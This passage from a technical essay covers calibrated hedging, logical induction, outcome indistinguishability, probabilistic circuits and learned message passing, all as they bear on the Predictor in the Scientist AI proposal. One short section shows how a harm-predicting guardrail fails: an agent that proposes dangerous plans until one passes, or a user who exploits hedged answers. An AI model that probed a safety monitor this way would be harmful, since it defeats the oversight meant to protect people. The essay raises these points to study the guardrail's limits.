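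Long chains may still be too rare to affect training much. Suppose each extra step makes a query half as common. Queries that need more than ten steps would make up about one in 1,000, and giving exact answers to these queries instead of answering 0.5 would lower the average loss by at most 0.0007. For queries that need more than 20 steps, the gain is at most 0.0000007. If a network's layers can handle 20 steps, training on such a mixture puts almost no pressure on it to develop a loop. The pressure is greater when developers deliberately train on long chains, as researchers do with networks for multi-step puzzles.

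## Calibrated uncertainty as a substitute for more computation

A network with too few layers for a long chain of steps can still report how often statements of that kind turn out to be true. This hedged probability is calibrated but less extreme than the exact posterior, because part of the computation is missing. The better this hedging works, the less a loop improves performance in training.

### The best answer for a limited predictor

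Let F be everything a network computes about a query before its last step turns the result into a probability. Two queries with the same F get the same answer. If a fraction p of the statements with a given F are true, the answer with the lowest average log loss is p, as in the lawn example. The best answer for a limited predictor is therefore P(Y = 1 | F), where Y is 1 if the statement is true. This answer conditions only on what the network has extracted from the evidence, whereas the exact posterior conditions on all of it.

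A network's best answer given its features is calibrated, however crude those features are. For example, a network that extracts no information from the queries does best by answering each one with the overall frequency of true statements.

The extreme case is the pseudorandom bit from the discussion of cryptography, for which 0.5 is the best feasible answer. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a distribution consistent with logic must give probability 1 to the output of any computation that finishes. So once the evidence determines the secret seed, the exact posterior for the bit is 0 or 1. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the same gap between exact and feasible answers for any outcome that is certain for half of all individuals and impossible for the rest. If no efficient observer can tell the halves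 apart, the best feasible estimate is 0.5 for everyone.

If no feasible method guesses a bit noticeably better than half the time, no feasible predictor has an average log loss noticeably below 1 bit, which is the loss from always answering 0.5 (using base-2 logarithms). To see why, suppose a predictor had an average loss of 1 − g bits. We could use it to guess each bit at random, choosing 1 with the predictor's probability for 1. By Jensen's inequality, these guesses would be right with probability at least 2^(g−1), which is 0.5035 for g = 0.01. A predictor that answers 0.9 or 0.1 without any basis has an average loss of 1.74 bits.

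### How much training gains from depth

Suppose a shallow network computes features F₁ and a deeper one computes features F₂ that refine them, meaning that F₂ determines F₁. If each network gives the calibrated probability for its own features, their average losses are the conditional entropies H(Y | F₁) and H(Y | F₂). The expected gain from depth is the difference,

H(Y | F₁) − H(Y | F₂) = I(Y; F₂ | F₁),

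which is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that F₂ adds about the answer when F₁ is already available. It also equals the average of D(p₂, p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' answers and D is the divergence from the excess-loss formula. The gain is zero only if the deeper features never change the answer.

Suppose that shallow features determine the answers to 99 percent of yes-or-no queries, and that the other 1 percent take forty dependent steps to answer and are coin flips without them. A shallow network that recognizes the hard queries can assign them probability 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit on each. Computing the forty steps would then reduce the average loss by 0.01 bit per query.

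If the hard queries look just like the easy ones, the gain is larger. Suppose a quick reading of any query suggests an answer that is always right on easy queries and right half the time on hard ones. That answer is right on 99.5 percent of queries, so the best prediction gives it probability 0.995, with an average loss of 0.045 bits. A loop that solved every query would eliminate this loss. Recognizing the hard queries, which may only require counting the links in a chain, would reduce it by 0.035 bits without solving any of them. Training will probably find that improvement first, leaving only 0.01 bits for the loop to eliminate.

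The gain from more computation may also come all at once. If two answers stay equally likely until the network has followed the last of forty links, a network that follows twenty has the same loss as one that follows none. Gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, then gets little signal until most of the procedure is in place.

### When a small gain is worth the cost

A loop takes up weights that the network could use for something else. The predictor described earlier stores answers to the most common of 10⁹ queries, which follow Zipf's law, and answers 0.5 to the rest. The true posteriors are 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose these queries make up 99 percent of the total, the forty-step queries make up the other 1 percent, and a loop needs as much room as a million stored answers.

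| Room for stored answers | Loss from giving up the last million | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.017 bits | 0.010 bits |
| 3 million | 0.010 bits | 0.010 bits |
| 100 million | 0.00025 bits | 0.010 bits |

In a small network, stored answers improve the log score more than the loop does. In a large network that has already learned the common queries, the loop improves it about forty times as much as the answers it replaces. A gain of 0.01 bit can therefore be enough to favor the loop in a large network but not in a small one. The log score does not penalize computing time, but in a network with a fixed number of layers, the layers that carry out the loop's forty steps cannot be used for other work.

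Developers can raise the gain by training on more hard queries. If half of the training queries need the forty steps, a loop gains 0.5 bits per query. Oversampling also miscalibrates a network that cannot recognize hard queries. The quick reading is right 75 percent of the time on the training mix, so the network learns to assign it a probability of 0.75. If only 1 percent of queries are hard after deployment, the correct probability is 0.995, and the network's loss is 0.38 bits per query higher than it would be at that probability. A network that solves the hard queries avoids this problem, because a correct solution does not depend on how common the query is.

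### Logical induction

Calibration on average is a weak standard, and two lines of theory define stronger ones for reasoners with limited computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts by distinguishing uncertainty about the world, such as the result of a coin toss nobody has seen, from uncertainty about the result of a known calculation, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Thinking longer resolves only the second kind. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind, because a perfect Bayesian is already certain of every digit.

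"Logical Induction" replaces full consistency with a betting test. Each day a reasoner sets prices between 0 and 1 dollar for shares in logical statements, and a share pays 1 dollar if its statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. Traders are programs that read the price history and place orders, and on day n each trader may use computing time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible winnings grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited sum before the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents a day afterwards. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

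Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm produces such prices. The algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. The proof requires traders' orders to vary continuously with prices, so that if a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

Several guarantees follow from the criterion:

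- If no efficient method predicts a sequence of distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Each price later goes to 0 or 1 dollar, once the calculation is finished.
- If exactly one of several statements must be true, their prices come to add up to 1 dollar, possibly long before anyone can tell which one it is.
- If infinitely many statements get a price near 80 cents and the fraction of them that are true settles down, it settles near 80 percent.

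Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner can cheat on calibration. If too few of its 80 percent predictions come true, it can assign 80 percent to statements it is sure are true. They therefore also prove a property they call unbiasedness. For any subsequence of statements that an efficient method can pick out, even a method that uses the prices, if the frequency of true statements converges, the average price converges to that frequency.

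That condition excludes some natural cases. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether all the statements in a block are true or all are false. A probability of 50 percent is right for every statement. Yet after a block of a billion true statements, at least 90 percent of the statements given that probability have turned out true. A trained predictor could have the same problem if many of its queries depend on one calculation it cannot do, because its hedged answers would then all err in the same direction.

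The guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. A logical inductor does more computation each day and revises its probabilities, while a network's forward pass stays the same length. Garrabrant and colleagues define good hedging but don't show that a network trained with the log score achieves it.

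### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork and colleagues give guarantees for a fixed tolerance and a predictor of fixed size. In their example, a medical board audits a predictor of five-year survival. The board receives patient files with outcomes that are either real or drawn at random using the predictor's probabilities. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every auditor in a given class accepts the two kinds of data with probabilities that differ by at most ε.

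The predictor's required size depends on what the auditors may do. In the bounds below, s is the size of the auditors' circuits, q is the number of questions an auditor may ask the predictor, and d is the length of a patient's description in bits. The bounds omit constant factors, and the last one is for auditors whose size is a fixed power of d and of the length of the predictor's code.

| What the auditor receives | Size that is enough for the predictor |
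|---|---|
| Files and outcomes | s/ε² |
| Files, outcomes and the predictions for those files | s/ε² |
| The right to question the predictor about any patient | s × q^O(1/ε²) |
| The predictor's code | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real process is. With auditors of a million gates and a tolerance of 0.1, s/ε² is 10⁸, even if computing the exact outcomes would take longer than the age of the universe. The construction starts with any predictor and searches for an auditor that can tell its outcomes from real ones. It then shifts the predictions to reduce the difference that the auditor detected, and repeats until no auditor succeeds. Each correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities by some minimum amount, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds.

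Auditors who see the predictions for their files enforce multi-calibration, which requires the predictor to be calibrated within every group on a given list as well as overall. If a small circuit can identify each group, a small predictor can be calibrated on all of them at once. This supports hedging as a substitute for more computation. But Dwork and colleagues stress that the predictions need not be close to the true probabilities, so the predictor may be wrong in ways that no efficient inspection can detect.

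Hedging works much less well when auditors can query the predictor. An auditor that cannot solve a hard problem itself can break it into smaller ones, query the predictor on those and combine the replies. If the predictor is right about the smaller problems, the auditor obtains the answer to the large one and can see that a prediction of 0.5 was a hedge. Dwork and colleagues build a ladder of such problems, starting with one that the auditors can solve. They assume that counting the groups of k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other takes a number of steps that grows as a power of the graph's size, with an exponent proportional to k. Under this assumption, a predictor that passes the audit must do nearly as much work as computing the outcomes exactly, although each auditor does far less.

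This may matter for the Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues describe its training as driven by removing inconsistencies. A training signal that compares a Predictor's answers to related queries resembles an auditor who can ask questions. If the signal is strong enough, hedging on the hard query while answering its parts correctly no longer gives the lowest loss, even if the training data never contain the answer to the hard query. Consistency training could therefore create more pressure toward computation than the log score on separate queries does.

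### Margins and abstention in the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' accuracy claims concern the limit of ample data and computation. These claims depend on the assumption that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers converge to the exact posterior on nearly all the queries it receives in use. Their argument does not cover harms from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

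From this assumption, Bengio and colleagues derive a property called epistemic caution. For a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query if it outputs a probability above 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. The share of such queries approaches zero as training continues. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries.

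An answer of 0.5 never counts as a failure of caution, however extreme the posterior, but a calibrated predictor can still fail. In the example with unrecognized hard queries, the predictor is perfectly calibrated, yet its answer of 0.995 is wrong on half of the hard queries, or 0.5 percent of all queries. With a tolerance of 0.02, each of these wrong answers is a failure.

Margins handle moderate errors. If the Predictor's answers are within δ of the posterior and an answer falls between ℓ + δ and h − δ, the posterior lies between ℓ and h. With δ = 0.03, an answer below 0.07 means the posterior is below 0.1. This requires a known bound on the error, which in Bengio and colleagues' version may fail with a small probability. Margins are useless for pseudorandom bits, because an answer of 0.5 is always off by 0.5 and only the full range from 0 to 1 is wide enough to allow for that error. The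 system then has to abstain by returning a "noprediction" symbol.

The system must distinguish a lack of computation from a lack of evidence to abstain in the right places, but both can produce an answer of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues point out that a statement such as "the posterior of y given x is below 0.6" is true or false, given the data, so the Predictor can receive it as a query. The posterior for a fair coin toss nobody has seen is 0.5, so the answer to this second query should be close to 1. The posterior for a pseudorandom bit is below 0.6 only if the bit is 0, so the best feasible answer is 0.5. An uncertain second answer is therefore a sign that computation is missing. This could be a practical test, but the same limited network has to answer the second query, and its answer is not guaranteed to be well calibrated.

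### Where hedging fails

A predictor can be calibrated overall and still make large errors. Suppose it answers 0.7 to two equally common groups of queries, and the statements are true 50 percent of the time in one group and 90 percent in the other. The predictor is calibrated overall but off by 0.2 in each group. The log score pushes a network to separate the groups if its features can do so, but the push is weak when one group is rare. Outcome indistinguishability with tolerance ε also allows large errors on rare groups. If a group makes up 0.1 percent of cases and ε is 0.01, a predictor can give probability 0 to outcomes that always occur in that group, because this changes the auditor's acceptance rate by at most 0.001.

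Users also choose what to ask, and people who answer easy questions themselves may pass on mostly hard ones. If half of the deployed queries are hard and the network cannot recognize them, the answers to which it assigns probability 0.995 are right only 75 percent of the time, and the excess loss is 1.1 bits per query. A hostile user can do more damage by picking a secret string that starts with 1, publishing its digest and asking whether the first bit is 1. The predictor assigns this probability 0.5, although it is always true.

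Selection can happen without a hostile user. Suppose a harm predictor rates 1 percent of dangerous plans as safe, and an agent keeps proposing dangerous plans until one passes. If the errors are independent, 300 proposals give a 95 percent chance that at least one passes.

Hedged estimates of harm are a problem even without selection. In the Scientist AI, a guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log odds of harm, relative to abstaining, by more than a threshold. Suppose 1,000 requests look alike to the Predictor, and only a long calculation would reveal which 20 of them lead to harm. If abstaining leaves a 0.1 percent chance of harm, the calibrated estimate of about 2 percent for each request raises the log odds by about 3. The guardrail therefore blocks all 1,000 if the threshold is 2, including the 980 harmless ones, and releases all of them if the threshold is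 4. Conservative margins favor the first outcome, but no threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Developers who find that the guardrail blocks too many useful answers will have a reason to add computation, whether or not the training loss rewards it.

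## Probabilistic circuits: exact answers in one pass

Stored answers and hedged probabilities both leave some error on hard queries. Another approach restricts the probabilistic model so that one fixed calculation gives the exact posterior for any evidence. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, 2020) brings many such models into one framework of the same name.

### Leaves, products and sums

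A probabilistic circuit is a network of simple arithmetic steps that takes an assignment of values and returns its probability. It has three kinds of node:

- A leaf holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable, and outputs the probability of that variable's value.
- A product node multiplies its inputs.
- A sum node multiplies each input by a fixed non-negative weight and adds the results, which makes it a mixture.

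A small example mixes two products over yes/no variables A and B. The component with weight 0.3 has P(A) = 0.9 and P(B) = 0.8. The component with weight 0.7 has P(A) = 0.2 and P(B) = 0.1. To find P(B), set both leaves for A to 1, since the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1, and run the circuit:

P(B) = 0.3 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.31

Another pass, with A and B both true, gives

P(A, B) = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23

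and dividing the two gives P(A | B) = 0.742. Without the evidence, P(A) is 0.41. A and B are independent within each component, but B is more common in the component where A is also common, so observing B raises the probability of A.

This method works for any choice of observed variables if the circuit is decomposable and smooth. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of every product node depend on separate sets of variables, and smooth if the inputs of every sum node depend on the same variables.

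To see why this is enough, suppose a query sums out a variable Z. In a decomposable circuit, only one input f of a product node depends on Z, so the other input g moves outside the sum:

Σ f(Z) × g = g × Σ f(Z)

At a sum node, the order of adding doesn't matter:

Σ (w₁f₁(Z) + w₂f₂(Z)) = w₁ Σ f₁(Z) + w₂ Σ f₂(Z)

Applying these two rules repeatedly moves the sum over Z down to the leaves for Z, each of which sums to 1. Setting those leaves to 1 and evaluating the circuit once therefore gives the exact marginal. This pass uses each connection once, so its running time is linear in the size of the circuit, however many variables the query sums out. A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals, so it takes two passes, which can run in parallel.

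The method fails without these properties. Suppose a product node multiplies two leaves for A, with P(A) = 0.9 and P(A) = 0.2. The true sum over A is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, but setting both leaves to 1 gives 1. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes the two properties as necessary and sufficient for summing out arbitrary sets of variables in one pass. Smoothness is easy to add to a circuit, but decomposability limits what a small circuit can represent.

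"One pass" means that the computer evaluates each node once. The pass can still be long. A chain of 1,000 time steps, written as a circuit in the obvious way, has around 2,000 layers, far more than a typical neural network. But the number of steps is the same for every query, so the circuit never does instance-specific iteration.

### Queries that need determinism

Some questions need a third property, determinism. A circuit is deterministic if, for every complete assignment, at most one input of each sum node is non-zero. The mixture over A and B is not deterministic, because both components give every assignment a positive probability.

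Determinism makes it possible to find the most probable explanation, the single most likely complete assignment given the evidence. The algorithm replaces each sum with a maximum, which is correct only if no two inputs to the same sum contribute to the same assignment. For example, suppose a sum node has weight 0.4 on a component that always gives "flu" and weight 0.3 on each of two components that always give "cold". The maximum picks flu, although cold has probability 0.6.

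Entropy, the average of −log p, has a similar problem, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms unless only one term is non-zero. Vergari and colleagues prove that computing it without determinism is coNP-hard, so a fast method would also solve every NP problem. Their general-purpose code took between 0.1 and 4.4 seconds to compute the entropy of deterministic circuits learned from the seven real data sets they show.

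Summing out variables can remove a circuit's determinism, and *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) notes that ensuring determinism afterwards is NP-hard. Finding the most likely values of a few variables while summing out the rest can therefore be hard even in a deterministic circuit. A predictor that returns only posterior probabilities does not need determinism.

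### Compiling a Bayesian network

A program can also build a circuit from an existing Bayesian network. For the lawn, the circuit has one sum node, with an input for each combination of sprinkler and rain. The weights are the probabilities from variable elimination: 0.09 for both, 0.21 for the sprinkler alone, 0.41 for rain alone and 0.29 for neither. Each input is a product of four leaves. Two fix the sprinkler and the rain, and the other two give the probabilities of wet grass and of clouds.

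This circuit has 20 connections. One pass with wet grass as evidence gives 0.6471, and a second pass that adds rain gives 0.4581. Both match the totals from enumeration. The circuit is deterministic because only one combination of sprinkler and rain can hold at a time, so replacing the sum with a maximum gives the most probable explanation of wet grass, which is a cloudy sky, rain and no sprinkler, with a joint probability of 0.324.

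Compilation stores the steps of variable elimination as a graph, so networks of small treewidth have small circuits. For other networks, compilation may take exponential time and produce a circuit too large to store. Query time is linear in circuit size, so queries on a very large circuit are also slow.

A compiled circuit also has to be large enough for the hardest evidence. Variable elimination can answer an easy query on the clause network quickly by leaving out the unobserved clauses. A circuit for the whole network has to cover every formula, so by the same argument as for trained predictors, its size cannot stay polynomial unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Compiling a new circuit for each query would avoid this problem, but the computation would then depend on the query again.

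### Lower bounds that need no conjecture

Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014), in *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*, proved that some simple formulas need exponentially large DNNFs, without assuming P ≠ NP or anything similar. DNNFs are decomposable logic circuits, with "and" gates in place of products and "or" gates in place of sums. Each formula consists of one clause "x or y" for each edge of an expander graph, in which each node has few edges but every group of up to half the nodes has many neighbors outside the group. The size of any DNNF for these formulas grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant above 0.

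1. Every satisfying assignment passes through some gate that depends on a substantial share of the variables, but at most half.
2. Because the graph is an expander, many clauses join a variable below this gate to one elsewhere.
3. Decomposability makes the two sides independent. If one assignment through the gate made x false and another made y false, combining their halves would give an assignment that the circuit accepts but that violates "x or y". So for each of these clauses, one of its two variables is true in every assignment through the gate.
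4. Only an exponentially small fraction of satisfying assignments make all those variables true, so the circuit needs exponentially many gates.

The result carries over to probabilistic circuits. Replacing sums with "or" and products with "and" turns a circuit with non-negative weights into a DNNF of about the same size that is true exactly where the probability is positive. A small Bayesian network can encode the formula using n fair coins and one node per clause, where each clause node has two parents. Fixing all the clause nodes to true in a circuit for this network leaves a circuit for the formula, so the network has no small decomposable circuit. This argument does not cover circuits with negative weights, which some researchers allow.

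*New Limits for Knowledge Compilation and Applications to Exact Model Counting* (Beame and Liew, 2015) gives a more familiar example. Suppose n people take n seats, one each. Any DNNF that checks whether a seating is valid has a size of at least about 2^(c√n), where c is a constant. A circuit that assigns seats one person at a time needs separate nodes for every set of seats that could already be taken, which is about a million sets for 20 people and 10¹⁸ for 60. But if the seating is random and we know where a few people sit, each remaining person is equally likely to be in any free seat. A short program can easily answer such queries, so a lower bound on circuit size does not show that the queries are hard.

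Both results concern particular formulas. Amarilli, Monet and Senellart (2017), in *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation*, prove a bound for every formula without "not" that has short clauses and uses each variable only a few times. If the gates of a circuit for such a formula all split the variables according to one fixed tree, the circuit's size must grow exponentially with the formula's treewidth. Conversely, they compile any logic circuit of small treewidth in time linear in its size.

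### Approximate circuits

People usually learn Bayesian networks from data, so a slightly wrong circuit would often be good enough. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2020) studies two standards of approximation. A weak approximation is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all assignments, while a strong approximation makes at most ε times as many errors as there are satisfying assignments.

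The difference between weak and strong approximation matters when few assignments satisfy the formula. Take strings of 10,000 bits that must pass 100 parity checks, each requiring an even number of ones among certain bits. If the checks are independent, one string in 2¹⁰⁰ passes, so a circuit that always outputs "false" is a very good weak approximation but useless for computing probabilities. With ε = 0.5, the bound by de Colnet and Mengel implies that for some such sets of checks, every deterministic decomposable circuit that is a strong approximation has at least 2⁹⁷ gates, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹.

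Gaussian elimination, by contrast, finds the exact posterior for any missing bit in polynomial time. A program with a loop can easily answer these serial queries, but a deterministic circuit of realistic size cannot represent them even roughly.

The proof by de Colnet and Mengel counts errors under the uniform distribution and requires circuits to be deterministic. They leave open the case of circuits that aren't deterministic. They also mention that other researchers efficiently built small approximate circuits for a family of simple Bayesian classifiers.

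Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, proved that it is NP-hard to approximate an arbitrary distribution to within a total variation distance of less than 1/4 with a model that computes marginals quickly, whether or not the model is deterministic. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The proof adds a variable Y to a formula so that the new formula's solutions are the old formula's solutions with Y true, plus one extra assignment with Y false. Under a uniform distribution over these solutions, P(Y) is 0 if the old formula is unsatisfiable and at least 1/2 otherwise, so one marginal query to the approximate model determines whether the old formula is satisfiable.

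Sampling from that target may be infeasible because it can require solving the formula. The theorem therefore has limited relevance to models trained on forward simulations, where sampling is easy by design.

Leland and Choi also found that some distributions over n × n grids of bits have a decomposable circuit of size proportional to n², but any circuit that is also deterministic needs exponential size, even if it may be off by nearly 1/16.

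### Constraints on language models

Circuits are useful alongside language models because a language model predicts only the next token. Suppose a sentence begins "The weather is" and must contain the word "winter". By Bayes' rule, the right probability for each next token is proportional to

P(token | text so far) × P("winter" appears | text so far, token).

The language model gives the first factor, but the second is a sum over all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens.

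*Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Van den Broeck, 2024) describes computing this sum with a hidden Markov model, which is easy to write as a circuit. The model had 4,096 hidden states and learned to imitate GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI language model, from text GPT-2 large generated. The test was CommonGen, a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing three to five given keywords in any order and any inflected form.

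Suppose the language model gives "cold" a probability of 0.5 and "typical" 0.1, and the circuit estimates that "winter" will follow with probability 0.02 after "cold" and 0.3 after "typical". The products are 0.01 and 0.03, so "typical" is now three times as likely as "cold". If the length of the sentence is fixed, the circuit gives probability 0 to any token that leaves no room for the keyword, so the finished sentence is certain to contain it. But the circuit's estimates are for the hidden Markov model and only approximate the language model's probabilities. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of keywords, because a straightforward circuit tracks which of them have already appeared, with 32 combinations for five keywords and about a million for 20.

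*Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) uses circuits to predict several bytes of text together. All four designs it compares are smooth and decomposable by construction, so sampling from the joint distribution over those bytes is efficient.

### Circuits as world models

A circuit trained on data could also serve as the whole world model. Every posterior would be exact under the learned model, and answers to different queries would be consistent because they would all come from the same joint distribution. Extra steps on a query could not lower the loss, so there would be no training pressure toward internal iteration. Lowering the loss would require different weights or a larger circuit. The pressure could return if a neural network chose the circuit's weights for each context, because that network would be doing part of the inference.

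Probabilistic circuits are limited in expressiveness. In the earlier example of 10,000 bits with 100 parity checks, a small circuit can treat the bits as independent coin flips. Its log loss is then 10,000 bits per string, only 1 percent worse than the 9,900 for the true distribution. But if all the bits are revealed except one that appears in a check, the circuit gives a probability of 0.5 for that bit, while the true posterior is 0 or 1. The circuit's answer is the exact posterior of a wrong model, so no computation at query time can correct it. A neural network with a loop could in principle learn to solve the parity equations.

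Developers can measure how well a circuit fits overall because it computes the exact probability of each complete observation. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess loss of 0.02 nats per observation means that the probability of any event is off by at most 0.1. Posteriors can still be badly wrong when the evidence is rare. If the evidence has a probability of 0.01, errors of up to 0.1 in the joint probabilities are compatible with any posterior, and a large model's excess loss per observation will usually be far more than 0.02 nats. Amortized networks also have trouble with rare evidence.

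A circuit also needs a fixed list of variables. The Predictor in the Scientist AI proposal has no such list, so a circuit could replace it only for particular subjects. The medical model of Walecki and colleagues has one, so it is a more natural candidate if its treewidth is small enough for compilation or a learned circuit fits it closely.

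## Learned message passing and graph neural networks

A probabilistic circuit fixes every arithmetic step before a query arrives, whereas belief propagation, which Judea Pearl published in 1982, repeats one simple step as many times as the graph requires. Researchers have since replaced that step with neural networks and trained them on hard inference and logic problems. The results show how much a trained network gains from extra rounds of computation on a single problem.

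### Belief propagation on a chain

In belief propagation, each variable repeatedly sends a message to each of its neighbors in the graph. A message holds one number for each value the neighbor could take. Let φᵢ be the direct evidence about variable i, such as its prior, and let ψᵢⱼ be the table for the link between i and j. In each round, i sends j the message

mᵢⱼ(xⱼ) = Σ φᵢ(xᵢ) × ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) × ∏ mₖᵢ(xᵢ),

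where the sum runs over the values of xᵢ and the product over all neighbors k of i except j. Leaving out j stops it from getting its own information back. The belief of variable i is

bᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ φᵢ(xᵢ) × ∏ mₖᵢ(xᵢ),

where the product now includes every neighbor. All messages start at 1.

Suppose three yes/no variables form a chain A–B–C. A is true with probability 0.2, B has the same value as A with probability 0.9, and C has the same value as B with probability 0.8. We observe that C is true. Each message below lists the number for "true" first.

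| Round | A to B | C to B | B to A | Belief in B | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.584 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.584 | 0.416 |

Both final beliefs are the exact posteriors. B needs one round because its neighbors are one link away, and A needs two because the observation of C is two links away.

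On any tree, belief propagation is exact after as many rounds as the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of links between any two variables. Cutting a link splits a tree in two, and the message across that link summarizes everything in the part it comes from. The messages that reach a variable therefore depend on separate sets of variables, so multiplying them counts each piece of evidence once. Other methods can take fewer rounds. On a chain of 1,000 variables, belief propagation takes 999 rounds, while combining the tables in pairs takes only ten.

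### Graphs with loops

On a graph with loops, belief propagation can count the same evidence more than once, because the evidence travels around a loop and returns as if it were new. Suppose three variables are all linked to each other, with weight 0.9 for each pair that agrees and 0.1 for each pair that disagrees. The only evidence favors A being true with probability 0.6. The links favor neither value, so the exact posterior for A is still 0.6. Belief propagation settles at 0.767 because A's own evidence comes back to it from both directions around the loop.

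With weaker links, the error can be very small. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) ran belief propagation on 500 random graphs, each with three to six variables and one or two loops. Belief propagation converged every time, and the average error was below 0.004 for every type of graph.

Message passing may never settle when there are many strong and conflicting links. In *In-Context Graphical Inference*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) tested it on spin glasses, models from physics in which random links favor agreement between some variables and disagreement between others. On fully connected spin glasses, the messages oscillated without end once the links were strong enough.

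### Learning the messages

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers hᵢ for each node and updates it in rounds:

new hᵢ = U(hᵢ, Σ M(hᵢ, hⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the neighbors j of i. M computes a message and U combines the incoming messages with the node's current state. Belief propagation fits this pattern if the network stores the messages as states and uses the two equations above for M and U. In a graph neural network, M and U are small neural networks, and training sets their weights. They could learn to correct for some of the double counting on loops, or learn a different procedure altogether.

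If all rounds of message passing share weights, a program can run any number of rounds and the network can iterate for as many as each instance needs, whereas giving each round its own weights fixes the number.

### Building belief propagation into a transformer

A transformer resembles a graph neural network in which every node is a neighbor of every other, with attention deciding which ones matter. Coppola uses this to construct belief propagation by hand. Each node becomes a token of eight numbers, including its current belief, a link table, its own index and a neighbor's index. Two attention heads look up the beliefs m₀ and m₁ of two neighbors, and the layer then computes

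new belief = m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁)).

This adds the log odds of the two beliefs. In Coppola's example, beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.727.

A computer-checked proof shows that, with suitable weights, one forward pass performs one round of this procedure. For a graph of depth d in which factors join up to k variables, d × ⌈log₂ k⌉ passes are enough, so a graph of depth 10 with k = 8 needs 30. Coppola states this result once in passes and once in layers, and the two versions agree if each pass has a single layer. In both, deeper graphs require more sequential computation.

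As Coppola describes it, the update uses only the two beliefs and not the link table. In the chain example, each message had to pass through a link table before B could combine it with the other. The construction therefore seems to cover full belief propagation only if the numbers it looks up are already messages about the node being updated.

The preprint's title rests on a much broader theorem, that any transformer with sigmoid activations performs belief propagation whatever its weights. The proof builds a graph from the network's attention pattern and weights, so that one layer's computation is one round of belief propagation on that graph by construction. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" but argues that equating the two computations is still informative. The theorem also holds for random weights, so it gives no reason to think a trained transformer computes the posterior for the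 question in its input.

Coppola trained a small transformer on 18,000 random models, each with two variables and one link, and it matched the exact posteriors on new models with an average error of about 0.0008. These models need only one round of message passing, so the experiment does not test whether training discovers repeated rounds. The network also used a different activation function, and Coppola acknowledges that its internal numbers need not match those of belief propagation.

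### NeuroSAT

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm et al., 2018) was an early test of whether a network can learn an iterative procedure from final answers. It trained a network called NeuroSAT on pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and the only label was whether each formula was satisfiable. NeuroSAT has a node for each literal and each clause. In every round, clauses receive messages from their literals, and literals receive messages from their clauses and their own negations. After the last round, each literal votes, and the votes determine the answer.

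Selsam and colleagues could recover satisfying assignments from the network, although they never trained it on solutions. When they ran it for more rounds, it also solved larger and harder formulas than any in its training set. After training only on random formulas, it solved some formulas that encoded other problems, such as graph coloring and clique detection. It was still not competitive with the best conventional solvers.

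The result from Selsam and colleagues weakens the concern that useful loops are too hard to learn from final answers alone. But they built the loop into the architecture, so training only had to find what each round should do.

*NSNet* (2022) brings the method closer to posterior queries by training a network to estimate the marginal probability of each variable, the share of satisfying assignments in which the variable is true. Rounding these probabilities to true or false solved many more formulas than training the network to output one particular solution. Training used ten rounds, and most of the methods tested solved more formulas when they ran for more rounds.

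### Learned and classical solvers in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons use random formulas because their difficulty is easy to control. With few clauses per variable, almost every formula has many solutions. For very large formulas, the chance that a solution exists drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at about 4.267 clauses per variable for 3-SAT and 9.931 for 4-SAT, where each clause has four literals.

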